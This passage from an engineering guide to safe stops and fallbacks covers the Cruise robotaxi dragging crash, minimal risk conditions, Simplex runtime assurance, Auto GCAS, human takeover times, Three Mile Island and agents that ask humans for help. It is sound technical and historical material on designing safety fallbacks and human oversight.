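Koopman reconstructed the San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023 from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crossing against the signal, in full view of the robotaxi |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; the car has sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h |
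| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic forces her to stop in the next lane |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.3 | The robotaxi recognises her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, reaching up to 12 km/h |
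| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | The car detects the wheel slip and starts to slow down |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on, with a tyre on her leg |

The car stood still for a twentieth of a second. Its software was designed to clear the lane after a side impact, and an error in its map also contributed to the decision to move. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had a poor view of anything so close to the bodywork. But a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software never identified them.

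The car stopped early only because of the spinning wheel. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Even then, what Cruise's design called an "immediate stop" was gradual and took three seconds.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear that it had hit someone, but by then it was already pulling over. If the car had waited about three seconds longer at its first stop, one of them would have been looking at the scene before the car moved again.

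California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, after a dispute over whether the company had told regulators about the dragging. On 7 November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, quotes Cruise's description of the defect, which could make the car try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a collision. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary in the 2 October collision. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, by which time Cruise no longer operated any driverless cars.

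### Hold after an unexplained contact

The crash supports the rule that a vehicle should stop after an unexplained contact and stay stopped until a person or system has established what it hit and where everyone is. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. He would require it to stay still until the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the car.

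That second condition matters because the Cruise software produced a wrong explanation. A rule that applied only when the software reported uncertainty would not have stopped the car from moving. A better test relies on separate evidence. If the car was tracking a person shortly before the impact and can no longer detect them, it should operate as if they may be underneath, whatever its collision detector reports.

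Waiting does fairly little harm by comparison. On a lane carrying 600 cars an hour, a three-minute hold delays about 30 of them. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as that delay, the car should hold whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds 1 in 10,000. The designer should decide in advance how to handle exceptions, such as a car that stops on a railway crossing or next to a fire.

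The car should hold its position rather than shut down, because it still needs its cameras and radio. Eight minutes after the Cruise crash, emergency crews used the car's link to ask the remote staff to keep it in place while the crews freed the pedestrian. The later decision about restarting includes who may release a car from such a hold.

Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of stalled robotaxis encouraged Cruise to clear the lane so quickly. Any rule about where cars should stop, even a sensible one, can create the same pressure.

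### A minimum standard for the minimal risk condition

Under SAE's definition, a stop in a live lane can count as a minimal risk condition, even if the car is exposed to traffic from behind or blocks an ambulance. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, argues for a minimum standard in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. He would split the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best that this car can reach, given everything that has gone wrong. The *expected* condition is what a working driving system should reach with the same vehicle on the same road. To meet the expected condition, the car must stop outside the travel lanes unless the road, or a part of the vehicle other than the driving system, makes that impossible.

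Smith's examples show that a driving system can do the best it can and still fall short of the standard. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets the standard. The same is true when a blizzard blocks a narrow road. But if the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check for a clear path to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. The driving system has still failed, because the vehicle can drive and the shoulder is free.

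He argues that the definition is circular without such a minimum. SAE distinguishes level 3 automation, in which a person must take over when prompted, from level 4, in which the system must reach a minimal risk condition without help. If any condition the system reaches counts as minimal risk, the system always succeeds, and any car that can stop in its own lane qualifies as level 4.

The consortium's list includes a lane stop after a large-scale conflict between sensors as a valid minimal risk condition, whereas Smith would count it as a failure if the road and the rest of the car were sound. Smith's position is stronger, because a manufacturer that has to record a failure has a reason to fit better backup sensors. He admits that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, for example with brake actuators.

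A floor could also encourage the kind of maneuver that injured the pedestrian in San Francisco, since the Cruise car was trying to leave the travel lane. Smith's wording can address this because a person under the car is part of the driving environment and prevents the car from moving, so the expected condition is to stay in place. Regulators would need to state this explicitly, and to judge a manufacturer by how often its cars fall short of the floor without requiring every car to try to reach the shoulder.

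Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, applies the argument to the Waymo cars that stalled in the blackout of December 2025. He considers a car arguably level 3 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. He also says police and fire crews in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the robotaxi companies by working around their stopped vehicles. SAE may adopt the UN rules' term, "mitigated risk condition". Smith calls that prospect unfortunate, and the new term would not set a minimum standard for stops either.

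### Match the stop to the hazard

The table applies these rules to common cases, but a designer still has to check each one against the particular machine and the people around it.

| Hazard | Kind of stop | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Person reaches into a fixed machine | Category 1, or category 0 if the machine stops just as fast without power | A relay that cuts the power even if the software fails |
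| Fault on a machine holding up a heavy part | Category 1, with the brake closed before the power goes off | A tested brake, and a second one if people work underneath |
| Person enters the area of a walking humanoid | Controlled halt, then sit or kneel before any loss of power | A speed limit, and enough distance for a stop in mid-step |
| Humanoid moving too fast to halt upright | Softened fall | Nobody within falling distance |
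| Fault while a robot is pouring or pressing | Short closing movement, then hold | A safe end position for each stage of the task |
| Car loses one sensor but can still steer and see | Shoulder stop or parking place | Reserve power, and a lane stop available throughout |
| Broken axle, or flooded or blocked road | In-lane stop | Hazard lights and a call for help |
| Car can no longer steer or find its lane | Straight stop | Brakes that work without the main driving system |
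| Contact with something the car cannot identify | Stop at once and hold | Power for cameras and radio, and a check for people underneath |

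## Design the fallback that keeps the system running

A jet can't stop in flight, so if its pilot faints, something else has to fly it. A car in a tunnel or on a narrow bridge may also have to keep moving until it reaches a safe place to stop. In such cases the designer has to provide a backup way of controlling the machine and decide when that backup takes over.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often have a controller that works well but they can't prove safe, such as a neural network or a complicated planning program. Testing alone is rarely enough to show that it is safe. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens about once in a billion flight hours or less, and nobody can fly a new controller for a billion hours before approving it.

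The Simplex architecture keeps the capable controller and adds two simpler parts, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. A fallback controller can keep the system safe, perhaps at the cost of speed or comfort. A decision module, or switch, chooses which of the two controls the machine. Many times a second, the parts go through the same cycle:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
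2. The switch predicts the state the machine would be in after that action.
3. If the fallback could still recover from that state, the machine carries out the action.
4. If not, the fallback takes over now, while it can still recover.
5. Once the machine is safe and stable again, the switch can return control to the main controller.

Engineers then have to verify only the fallback and the switch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can retrain or replace the main controller without repeating that work, but also warn that engineers still need some confidence in that controller.

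### The recoverable set

Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, so its present state breaks no safety rule, but no brakes could prevent the crash. Engineers call such a state admissible but not recoverable. A state is recoverable if the fallback could take over at that moment and keep the system within the safety rules from then on.

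Let *x* be the system's state, such as its position and speed, and let *A* be the set of admissible states. Let *φ*(*t*, *x*) be the state the system reaches after *t* seconds if the fallback takes over at *x*. The recoverable set is then:

*R = { x : φ(t, x) is in A for every t ≥ 0 }*

The recoverable set *R* depends on the fallback as well as the machine. A fallback that can steer around an obstacle has a larger *R* than one that can only brake.

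Take a delivery van that approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with a fallback that brakes at 5 metres per second every second. At distance *d*, speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the van can recover if:

*d ≥ v²/(2a)*

At this speed the limit is 10 metres, but the switch has to act before the van is that close. It checks only every 0.1 seconds, and the main controller might be accelerating at, say, 2 metres per second every second until the next check. The brakes also take 0.2 seconds to take effect.

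| What the designer allows for | Latest switching point |
|---|---|
| Braking distance only | 10.0 m |
| One more step of acceleration before the next check | 11.4 m |
| A 0.2-second delay in the brakes | 13.5 m |
| A wet road, with braking at 3 instead of 5 | 20.4 m |

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the general form of this margin. The designer shrinks the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one time step, and the system switches to the fallback when the state reaches the edge of the smaller set.

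The set for the van can be calculated with one line of algebra. For a machine with many moving parts, calculating the full set can be impossible, so the switch may instead simulate the fallback from each proposed next state. The simulated path has to end in a state that stays safe, such as a standstill in a suitable place for a van, a holding circle for an aeroplane or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. Simulation needs far less preparation, but Hobbs and colleagues caution that a longer predicted path is more sensitive to errors.

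*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that even the fallback need not be proved safe in advance. The system checks each new fallback plan as it runs and stores the last one that passed. If the next plan fails the check, the machine follows the stored one. This allows a neural network to serve as the fallback, although the checker and its model of the machine still have to be correct.

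### Taking over smoothly

A simple switch can flip back and forth. If the van's main controller accelerates whenever it has control and the fallback brakes, control may switch every tenth of a second, which wears out the brakes and alarms the passengers. One remedy is to require a larger margin for returning control to the main controller than for taking it away. Another is a latch, which keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed delay or a person's approval.

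A safety filter avoids the abrupt change by altering the main controller's command only as much as necessary. Let *h* be the van's spare distance, *d* − *v*²/(2*a*). The filter allows *h* to shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. If it may shrink by at most *h* metres per second, the highest acceleration the filter permits is:

*u = a(h/v − 1)*

At 10 metres per second with 20 metres to spare, the acceleration limit is 5 metres per second squared, which doesn't restrict normal driving. With 10 metres to spare, the limit is zero, so the van can't speed up. With 5 metres to spare, the van must brake at half strength, and with none, it must brake fully. The intervention is smoother but starts earlier, so the van loses some speed it could safely have kept.

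### Plans that include a way out

These methods check one action at a time. Contingency planning looks further ahead and requires every plan to include a backup path that ends safely.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides responses to an identified hazard into two classes. A *task-preserving* response, such as the van's filter, corrects the vehicle's commands so that the trip can continue. A *task-terminating* response, such as pulling over after a steering fault, abandons the trip and must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition in a finite time without breaking the safety rules on the way.

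Both classes assume that the system has identified what has gone wrong, but often it hasn't yet. Suppose a parked lorry hides a pedestrian crossing 25 metres ahead of the van. The planner can prepare one path for an empty crossing and another for an occupied one, with a shared first part. The van needs 12 metres to stop, including the delay in the brakes, so it can travel 13 metres, or 1.3 seconds, before the two paths must separate. If the crossing will come into view within that time, the van can keep its speed for now. If not, the shared part must include slowing down.

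The planner carries out only the first step, then plans again with the latest information. Each path must finish in a recoverable state to guarantee safety after the plan ends. The probability that someone is on the crossing can affect how cautiously the van drives, but a low probability doesn't justify dropping the stopping path. Each extra uncertainty multiplies the number of paths. Ten nearby cars that might each yield or cut in give 1,024 combinations, so real planners consider only some of them.

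Zheng and colleagues find that designers mostly have the system respond to internal faults after detecting them, and increasingly use branching plans for the behaviour of other road users. That division makes sense when a fault is obvious. A sensor that slowly drifts out of calibration is more like the hidden crossing, because the system has to act before it knows which situation it is in.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

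The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is among the best evidence that a fallback can work outside the laboratory. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

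The main controller here is the pilot, and the fallback is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull of about 5 g. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would follow and compares it with a stored terrain map. Air Force Reserve Command explains that the system starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, which includes a safety buffer, and continues it until the aircraft is certain to clear the ground.

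Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when equipment it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this ranking was critical to pilots' acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

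The designers had to decide how late the system should take over. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the recovery manoeuvre would just scrape the ground. An alert pilot would have acted by then, so a takeover after this limit doesn't interfere with normal flying.

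The system returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear. This can happen before a pilot who has fainted recovers. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) gives an average of 12 seconds of incapacity and another 15 of recovery. But the system keeps monitoring afterward, so it can act again if the aircraft starts another dive.

Counts of the aircraft saved by automatic ground collision avoidance differ. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Aviationist reports that the Air Force's 2022 count was 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Lockheed Martin accepted only one of the three F-22 cases, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and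 its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one of the other two, the software sounded a warning and the pilot recovered without an automatic manoeuvre.

Each count relies on a judgement about what would have happened without the system, but there is little doubt when an unconscious pilot is in a steep dive. The counts leave out crashes the system failed to prevent, so they don't give a success rate. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes. A dozen saved aircraft are still strong evidence for the system, especially since shutting down a jet in a dive wouldn't save anyone.

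The US Navy has since tested a related system on its older F/A-18 Hornets. It warns the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes 64 test flights, including 16 to check for false warnings and recoveries.

Auto GCAS also has an unusually easy problem. The ground doesn't move, engineers know how the jet performs, and climbing is almost always the right response. A driverless car has to deal with moving obstacles, and no single manoeuvre is right for all of them.

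Garmin's Autoland is a task-terminating counterpart for civil aircraft. If the pilot is incapacitated, it chooses an airport, radios air traffic control and lands the plane. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft had the system by October 2026, but that it had only one recorded activation in a real emergency. In that case, a plane lost cabin pressure in December 2025 and Autoland landed it successfully near Denver. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* cites a statement by the plane's owner that the two pilots on board had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take over. One success shows that the system can work in a real emergency, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

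### Degraded modes

A fallback can put the system in a degraded mode and leave the main controller in charge instead of replacing it.

Reducing speed is often the most effective restriction. Suppose the van can normally see 30 metres ahead, but a fault cuts this to 10. With the same allowances for the switch and the brakes on a dry road, its highest safe speed falls from about 56 km/h to 30. The van can keep slightly more than half its speed with a third of its view because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Both speeds assume a stationary obstacle and would be lower with oncoming traffic.

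Restricting where a system operates can help when a fault matters only in some places. A car with a failed rear sensor might continue on quiet streets but stay off motorways, where it would have to change lanes. Some planners treat the area a failed sensor no longer covers as if it were occupied, so the car avoids manoeuvres it can't check.

The designer can also reduce a controller's authority. Zheng and colleagues describe a drone that continues with the pilot's last commands after losing its radio link, but an onboard program alters those commands if they would take the drone outside its permitted area. One proposed system for tyre blowouts gives the driver's steering less weight if the driver appears to panic, since a sudden jerk of the wheel could make the car spin.

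The designer has to choose the degraded mode before choosing the hardware. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) argue in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* that a car can need different equipment to keep driving after a fault than to make one safe stop. A backup camera that covers the path to the shoulder may be enough for a stop, but not for another 20 kilometres of junctions and lane changes. If a car has only the equipment for stopping, its software shouldn't let it keep driving after a fault.

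### How fallbacks fail

The guarantee that a fallback can recover depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. Suppose the van's designer assumes a dry road and sets the switch at 13.5 metres, but the road is wet. The switch and brakes work as designed, but the van still hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h. If neither the main controller nor the fallback's model accounts for ice, both can be wrong in the same way. The van could measure its grip and adjust the switching point, or always assume a wet road and accept earlier interventions.

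Like voting sensors, the main controller and the fallback can share a fault, for example in a camera or map that both use. Suppose the main controller fails once in 10,000 hours and the fallback fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, they happen together once in 10 million hours. If 5% of the main controller's failures also disable the fallback, the two fail together about 50 times as often.

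A shared fault can also make an intervention dangerous. On the Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS pushed the nose down because it relied on a false reading from one sensor. Hobbs and colleagues note that a navigation failure could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS's self-checks are meant to disable it before that happens, which leaves the pilot without its protection but no worse off than before the system existed.

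Many safety proofs for driverless cars depend on nearby drivers obeying traffic rules. If those drivers break the rules, a sudden fallback manoeuvre can itself cause a collision. But if the planner has to allow for any car swerving at any moment, it may find no safe path and leave the vehicle stuck in traffic, which researchers call the "frozen robot problem".

A degraded mode can also become permanent, because the system still works and so the repair seems less urgent. Suppose the one remaining backup has a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour. The chance that it fails during a two-hour trip is 0.02%, but over six months of continuous operation it is about 35%. Buncefield's tanks similarly ran for months without a working high-level switch.

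Successful interventions can hide problems too. An autopilot can compensate for ice on the wings until it reaches its limits and disconnects, leaving a pilot who may be out of practice with an aircraft that is suddenly hard to fly. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports a US safety committee's warning that overreliance on autopilot and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes. Similarly, a learned controller may never learn to avoid errors that a safety filter keeps correcting during training.

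The designer should give each degraded mode an expiry time or distance, as with a bypassed safety system. The system should record every intervention. If the fallback starts to act twice as often as usual, engineers need to investigate even if it has succeeded every time.

### When to prefer intervention

Intervention should take priority over shutdown when it meets five conditions:

1. Stopping would leave at least as much expected harm as intervening, counting everyone affected and the cost of each response.
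2. The fallback has recovered the real system in tests that covered the worst conditions the designer expects.
3. No single credible fault can disable both the main controller and the fallback, or make the fallback dangerous.
4. The switch acts before the last recoverable moment and rarely acts without need.
5. The intervention leads to a safe state within a stated time, or to a degraded mode that expires.

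Auto GCAS does well on most of these conditions. It is weakest on the third because it needs working navigation, but the pilot is normally still there if it switches itself off. Grid operators apply the first condition when they require generators to stay connected during a brief disturbance, since a mass disconnection could do more harm than the disturbance.

A robotaxi with a sensor that may be faulty should pull into a free parking place if there is one beside it. In a tunnel with no shoulder, driving slowly to the exit may be safer than stopping in the lane, but only if the remaining sensors cover the route and detect obstacles far enough ahead for the car to stop. The car shouldn't enter the tunnel if a likely fault would leave it with neither a safe place to stop nor a tested way to continue.

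## Decide whether a machine or a person makes the call

A fallback can keep a system running and a hold can allow more time, but a person or a machine still has to choose the response. People are better than most software at recognising situations that nobody planned for, but they are much slower. The designer therefore first has to check whether a person would have time to decide.

### The time a person needs

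Before a human decision can have any effect, the system has to detect the hazard and alert the person, who then has to make sense of the alert, choose a response and carry it out. All of this must fit inside the time budget:

*detection + alert + judgement + action ≤ time budget*

Suppose a small leak in a reactor's cooling circuit leaves 60 minutes to start a backup pump. The instruments raise the alarm within 1 minute, the crew needs 12 minutes to work out what has happened, and starting the pump takes 4. The total is 17 minutes, so the crew can make the call. If a large pipe breaks and leaves only 5 minutes, the plant has to start the pump automatically.

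A car travelling at 50 km/h towards an obstacle 40 metres away must start braking within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) cites a review of 129 studies in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over from an automated system. Even if the car detected the obstacle and alerted the driver instantly, an average driver would react too late, so the car has to brake by itself.

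### The 30-minute practice

The 12 minutes for the reactor crew's judgement is the least certain number in the example. Nuclear designers avoid relying on such estimates for fast faults. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects automatic protection to keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without help from the operators (*Early initiation of safety systems*, 2024). The 30 minutes start when the control room receives the signal that protection is needed.

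For the small leak, the designer would have to allow 30 minutes for judgement instead of 12. The total would rise to 35 minutes, which is still within the time available. But if someone had to walk to a valve and open it by hand, which might take 30 minutes, the total would be 61 minutes and the plan would fail. If the leak left only 20 minutes, a real crew would probably finish in 17, but the designer would still be expected to automate the response.

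The 30-minute figure rests on the premise that people make the most errors just after an event begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms at once. ONR states that the figure is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need.

American practice began with a shorter period that had no firmer basis. Designers often used a "ten-minute rule," for which Bott and Haas, in *Safety Related Operator Action*, found no written basis. When a committee put the rule into a draft standard in 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission objected and suggested much longer periods, such as an hour. A 1976 draft set 10 minutes for the mildest class of event it covered and 20 for the two more serious classes, although its drafters acknowledged that they lacked the data to justify specific values. *Criteria for safety-related nuclear-power-plant operator actions* reports that 24 groups of operators,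 later tested in a simulator, generally responded within the draft's limits. The current American standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out methods for calculating and validating the time each action needs.

Error rates justify the practice better than response times do. In a 1982 evaluation, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. If these assumptions are roughly right, a crew is about 100 times as likely as a machine to fail early on. But they were rough, and NRC's *Item B-17* warns that a more detailed analysis could have changed the resulting estimate of costs and benefits by a factor of 10 to 100.

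The NRC eventually closed the issue without requiring more automation, partly because plants had improved their training and emergency procedures. The new procedures were based on symptoms, such as a falling water level, so operators could respond before they knew which pipe had broken. Not having to identify the break first shortens the judgement term in the inequality.

Some jobs need far less than 30 minutes. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already in control of the load, can recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping the crane.

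### Takeover times in cars

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically while the driver does something else, gives the driver seconds to respond, compared with the half an hour allowed in nuclear practice. The car asks the driver to take over and must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car can start a minimal risk manoeuvre after 10 seconds, or sooner if there is a severe failure.

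The takeover times in the review averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79, so even ten seconds may not always be enough. A designer who allowed only the average time would give many drivers too little time. Drivers also tend to take longer when they have more time. In one experiment that Karakaya describes, drivers put their hands on the wheel after 1.45 seconds when they had 5 seconds to respond, and after 1.79 seconds when they had 7. A takeover time measured under one time limit may therefore not apply under another.

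A driver who has been reading when they take the wheel still has to work out where the other cars are and what those cars are about to do, and may also be out of practice.

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at the regulation's limit of 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres. The car therefore needs more than half a kilometre of warning. That is realistic for a motorway exit on its map, but not for a load that has just fallen off a lorry. When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to begin an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver.

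Both the reactor and the car therefore have to operate without human help while a person gets ready. The driver can have less time because driving is a familiar task and the car can stop itself if the driver never responds.

### Three Mile Island

Operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania made their most damaging decision less than five minutes into an emergency. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed. It meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

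About two minutes in, the falling pressure triggered the emergency pumps, which began forcing water into the reactor. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. The level was high and rising, partly because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into the tank. They had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They concluded that the system had too much water, shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to a trickle.

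The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the staff had left the emergency cooling on. The NRC calls the accident a turning point that led it to focus more on human factors.

The accident also shows that automation protects a plant less well when operators can turn it off. If automatic pumps fail once in 10,000 demands but operators wrongly turn them off once in 100, the protection fails about once in 100 demands. More reliable pumps would barely change that figure. ONR therefore expects designers to prevent operators from disabling or reducing a working safety system while the plant still signals a need for it. Such a restriction would have prevented the operators at Three Mile Island from cutting the flow while the pressure remained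 low.

### When overriding is right

A lock of that kind can also prevent people from overriding a machine that is wrong. In November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was flying from Bilbao to Munich when two of the three sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow froze in position. The flight computers used those two sensors because their readings agreed, and rejected the third, which was working. The computers then calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed its nose down.

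The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots levelled off by pulling back on the controls. After consulting engineers on the ground, they switched off one of the units that supplied air data. The computers changed to a mode without that protection, and the crew landed safely.

In both cases people overrode a protective system that was responding to its sensors as designed. The operators at Three Mile Island relied on a water level reading that conflicted with the falling pressure. Leaving the pumps on might have overfilled the system, but turning them off uncovered the core. The pilots could check the protective system's response against their airspeed and the aircraft's attitude, and they switched off the unit only after they had the aircraft under control and had taken advice.

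Overriding an automatic protection should require evidence from a separate instrument, and the designer should compare the harm of a wrong override with the harm of leaving the protection on. If the protection itself could cause an accident within seconds, as on the 737 MAX, the override has to be quick and obvious. If leaving it on does little harm for half an hour, a second person has time to check.

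### Who may stop and who may override

Many factories, building sites and oil platforms let any worker stop a job that looks dangerous, but only a few people can restart it or override the stop. One person is enough to trigger the stop, as one sensor is in a one-out-of-*N* voting system, but removing it takes agreement.

Suppose ten people are working near a machine and each has a 30% chance of noticing a hazard. If only the supervisor can stop the machine, the chance of a stop is 30%. If all ten can, and they notice hazards independently, the chance is 97%. False stops increase too. If each person mistakenly stops the machine once every five years, the group does so twice a year. Catching more hazards is usually worth the extra false stops if the stopped state is safe, but this arrangement depends on managers not punishing people for honest mistakes.

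The rule goes wrong if "stop" means switching off whatever is running. At Three Mile Island, stopping the pumps removed the protection. A better wording is that anyone may start a protective action but few may cancel it. ONR, for example, lets operators start a safety system early but not cancel its correct action. The rule also needs exceptions where stopping can kill, as with a ventilator or an aircraft past V1. Who may order a widely used AI service to be shut off is a separate problem.

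The decision is harder for cars because a driver may have good reason to cancel a stop. Under Regulation 157, the driver can end a minimal risk manoeuvre by steering firmly for long enough, or by holding the wheel while braking or accelerating, but the car can block an input that would cause an imminent collision. The principles of Germany's road research institute would always let the driver override the car, while SAE's definitions allow a highly automated car to prevent the driver from taking over to reduce the risk of a crash.

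In Karakaya's four studies, drivers intervened mainly because they wanted a different manoeuvre from the one the car had chosen. Giving them information about traffic in the neighbouring lanes could reduce the risk of a collision. That seems a better first step than preventing them from intervening, because their view of the road may be the only check on a faulty sensor.

### Systems that ask for help

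A designer can have the system request help when it needs it, so that a person doesn't have to watch it all the time. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people using a web agent called CowPilot spent an average of only 23.9 seconds intervening in a standard task, but they had to monitor it continuously because it could not request help.

An agent that asks for help too often is of little use, but it may do something irreparable if it asks too rarely. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this trade-off mathematically. At each step, an agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The aim is to come as close as possible to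 the mentor's own chance while asking less and less often.

They first prove that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the right action in one gives no clue about the right action in another. The agent has to guess in every region it hasn't asked about, and the small risks add up. If each wrong guess has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that makes 5,000 wrong guesses has less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

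The positive result needs further assumptions:

1. An action that the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.
2. The mentor follows a consistent policy from a known family that is simple enough to learn.
3. The agent can measure exactly how far a situation is from those it has asked about.
4. The mentor answers before the agent has to act.

The agent then works out what it would do and looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is close enough, the agent acts; otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the gap between agent and mentor and the rate of asking approach zero as the number of steps grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends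 the result to agents that must also perform a task well in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

The guarantee is weak for complicated situations. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the limit on the number of questions an agent asks over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Leaving out constants, an agent that makes a million decisions might need about 32,000 questions when *n* is 1, but more than 500,000 when *n* is 10. Describing the situation of a real robot or software agent may take far more than ten numbers.

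The third assumption is also doubtful, because common methods for detecting unfamiliar images miss more than half of them. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so the agent will be careless if its mentor is.

The fourth assumption fails when the mentor is slow to answer. In the proofs, effectively nothing happens until the answer arrives, but a moving robot has to keep doing something in a situation it has just identified as unfamiliar. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second and the answer takes two seconds. If each unguided decision has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of one before the answer arrives is 18%. If the robot can wait in a way that reduces the risk to 0.01% per decision, that chance falls to 0.2%. A system that asks for help therefore needs a safe way to wait, or it has to ask before it reaches the dangerous situation.

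Several systems may also need the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a group of software agents that share one human, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If the person is available in a quarter of the periods and ten agents ask at once, the last answer takes 40 periods on average. Waymo had a similar backlog during the San Francisco blackout, when its cars sent large numbers of confirmation requests.

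Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other useful work may do better to ask earlier, because it can do that work while it waits. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw its question if it finds it. No ranking that scores each question separately is always optimal, because answering one delays all the others. In their simulations, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other had a total penalty 18% to 31% lower than three common rules. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that each period of delay on a given task adds the same penalty, but a sudden hazard usually gets worse over time.

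### When no answer comes

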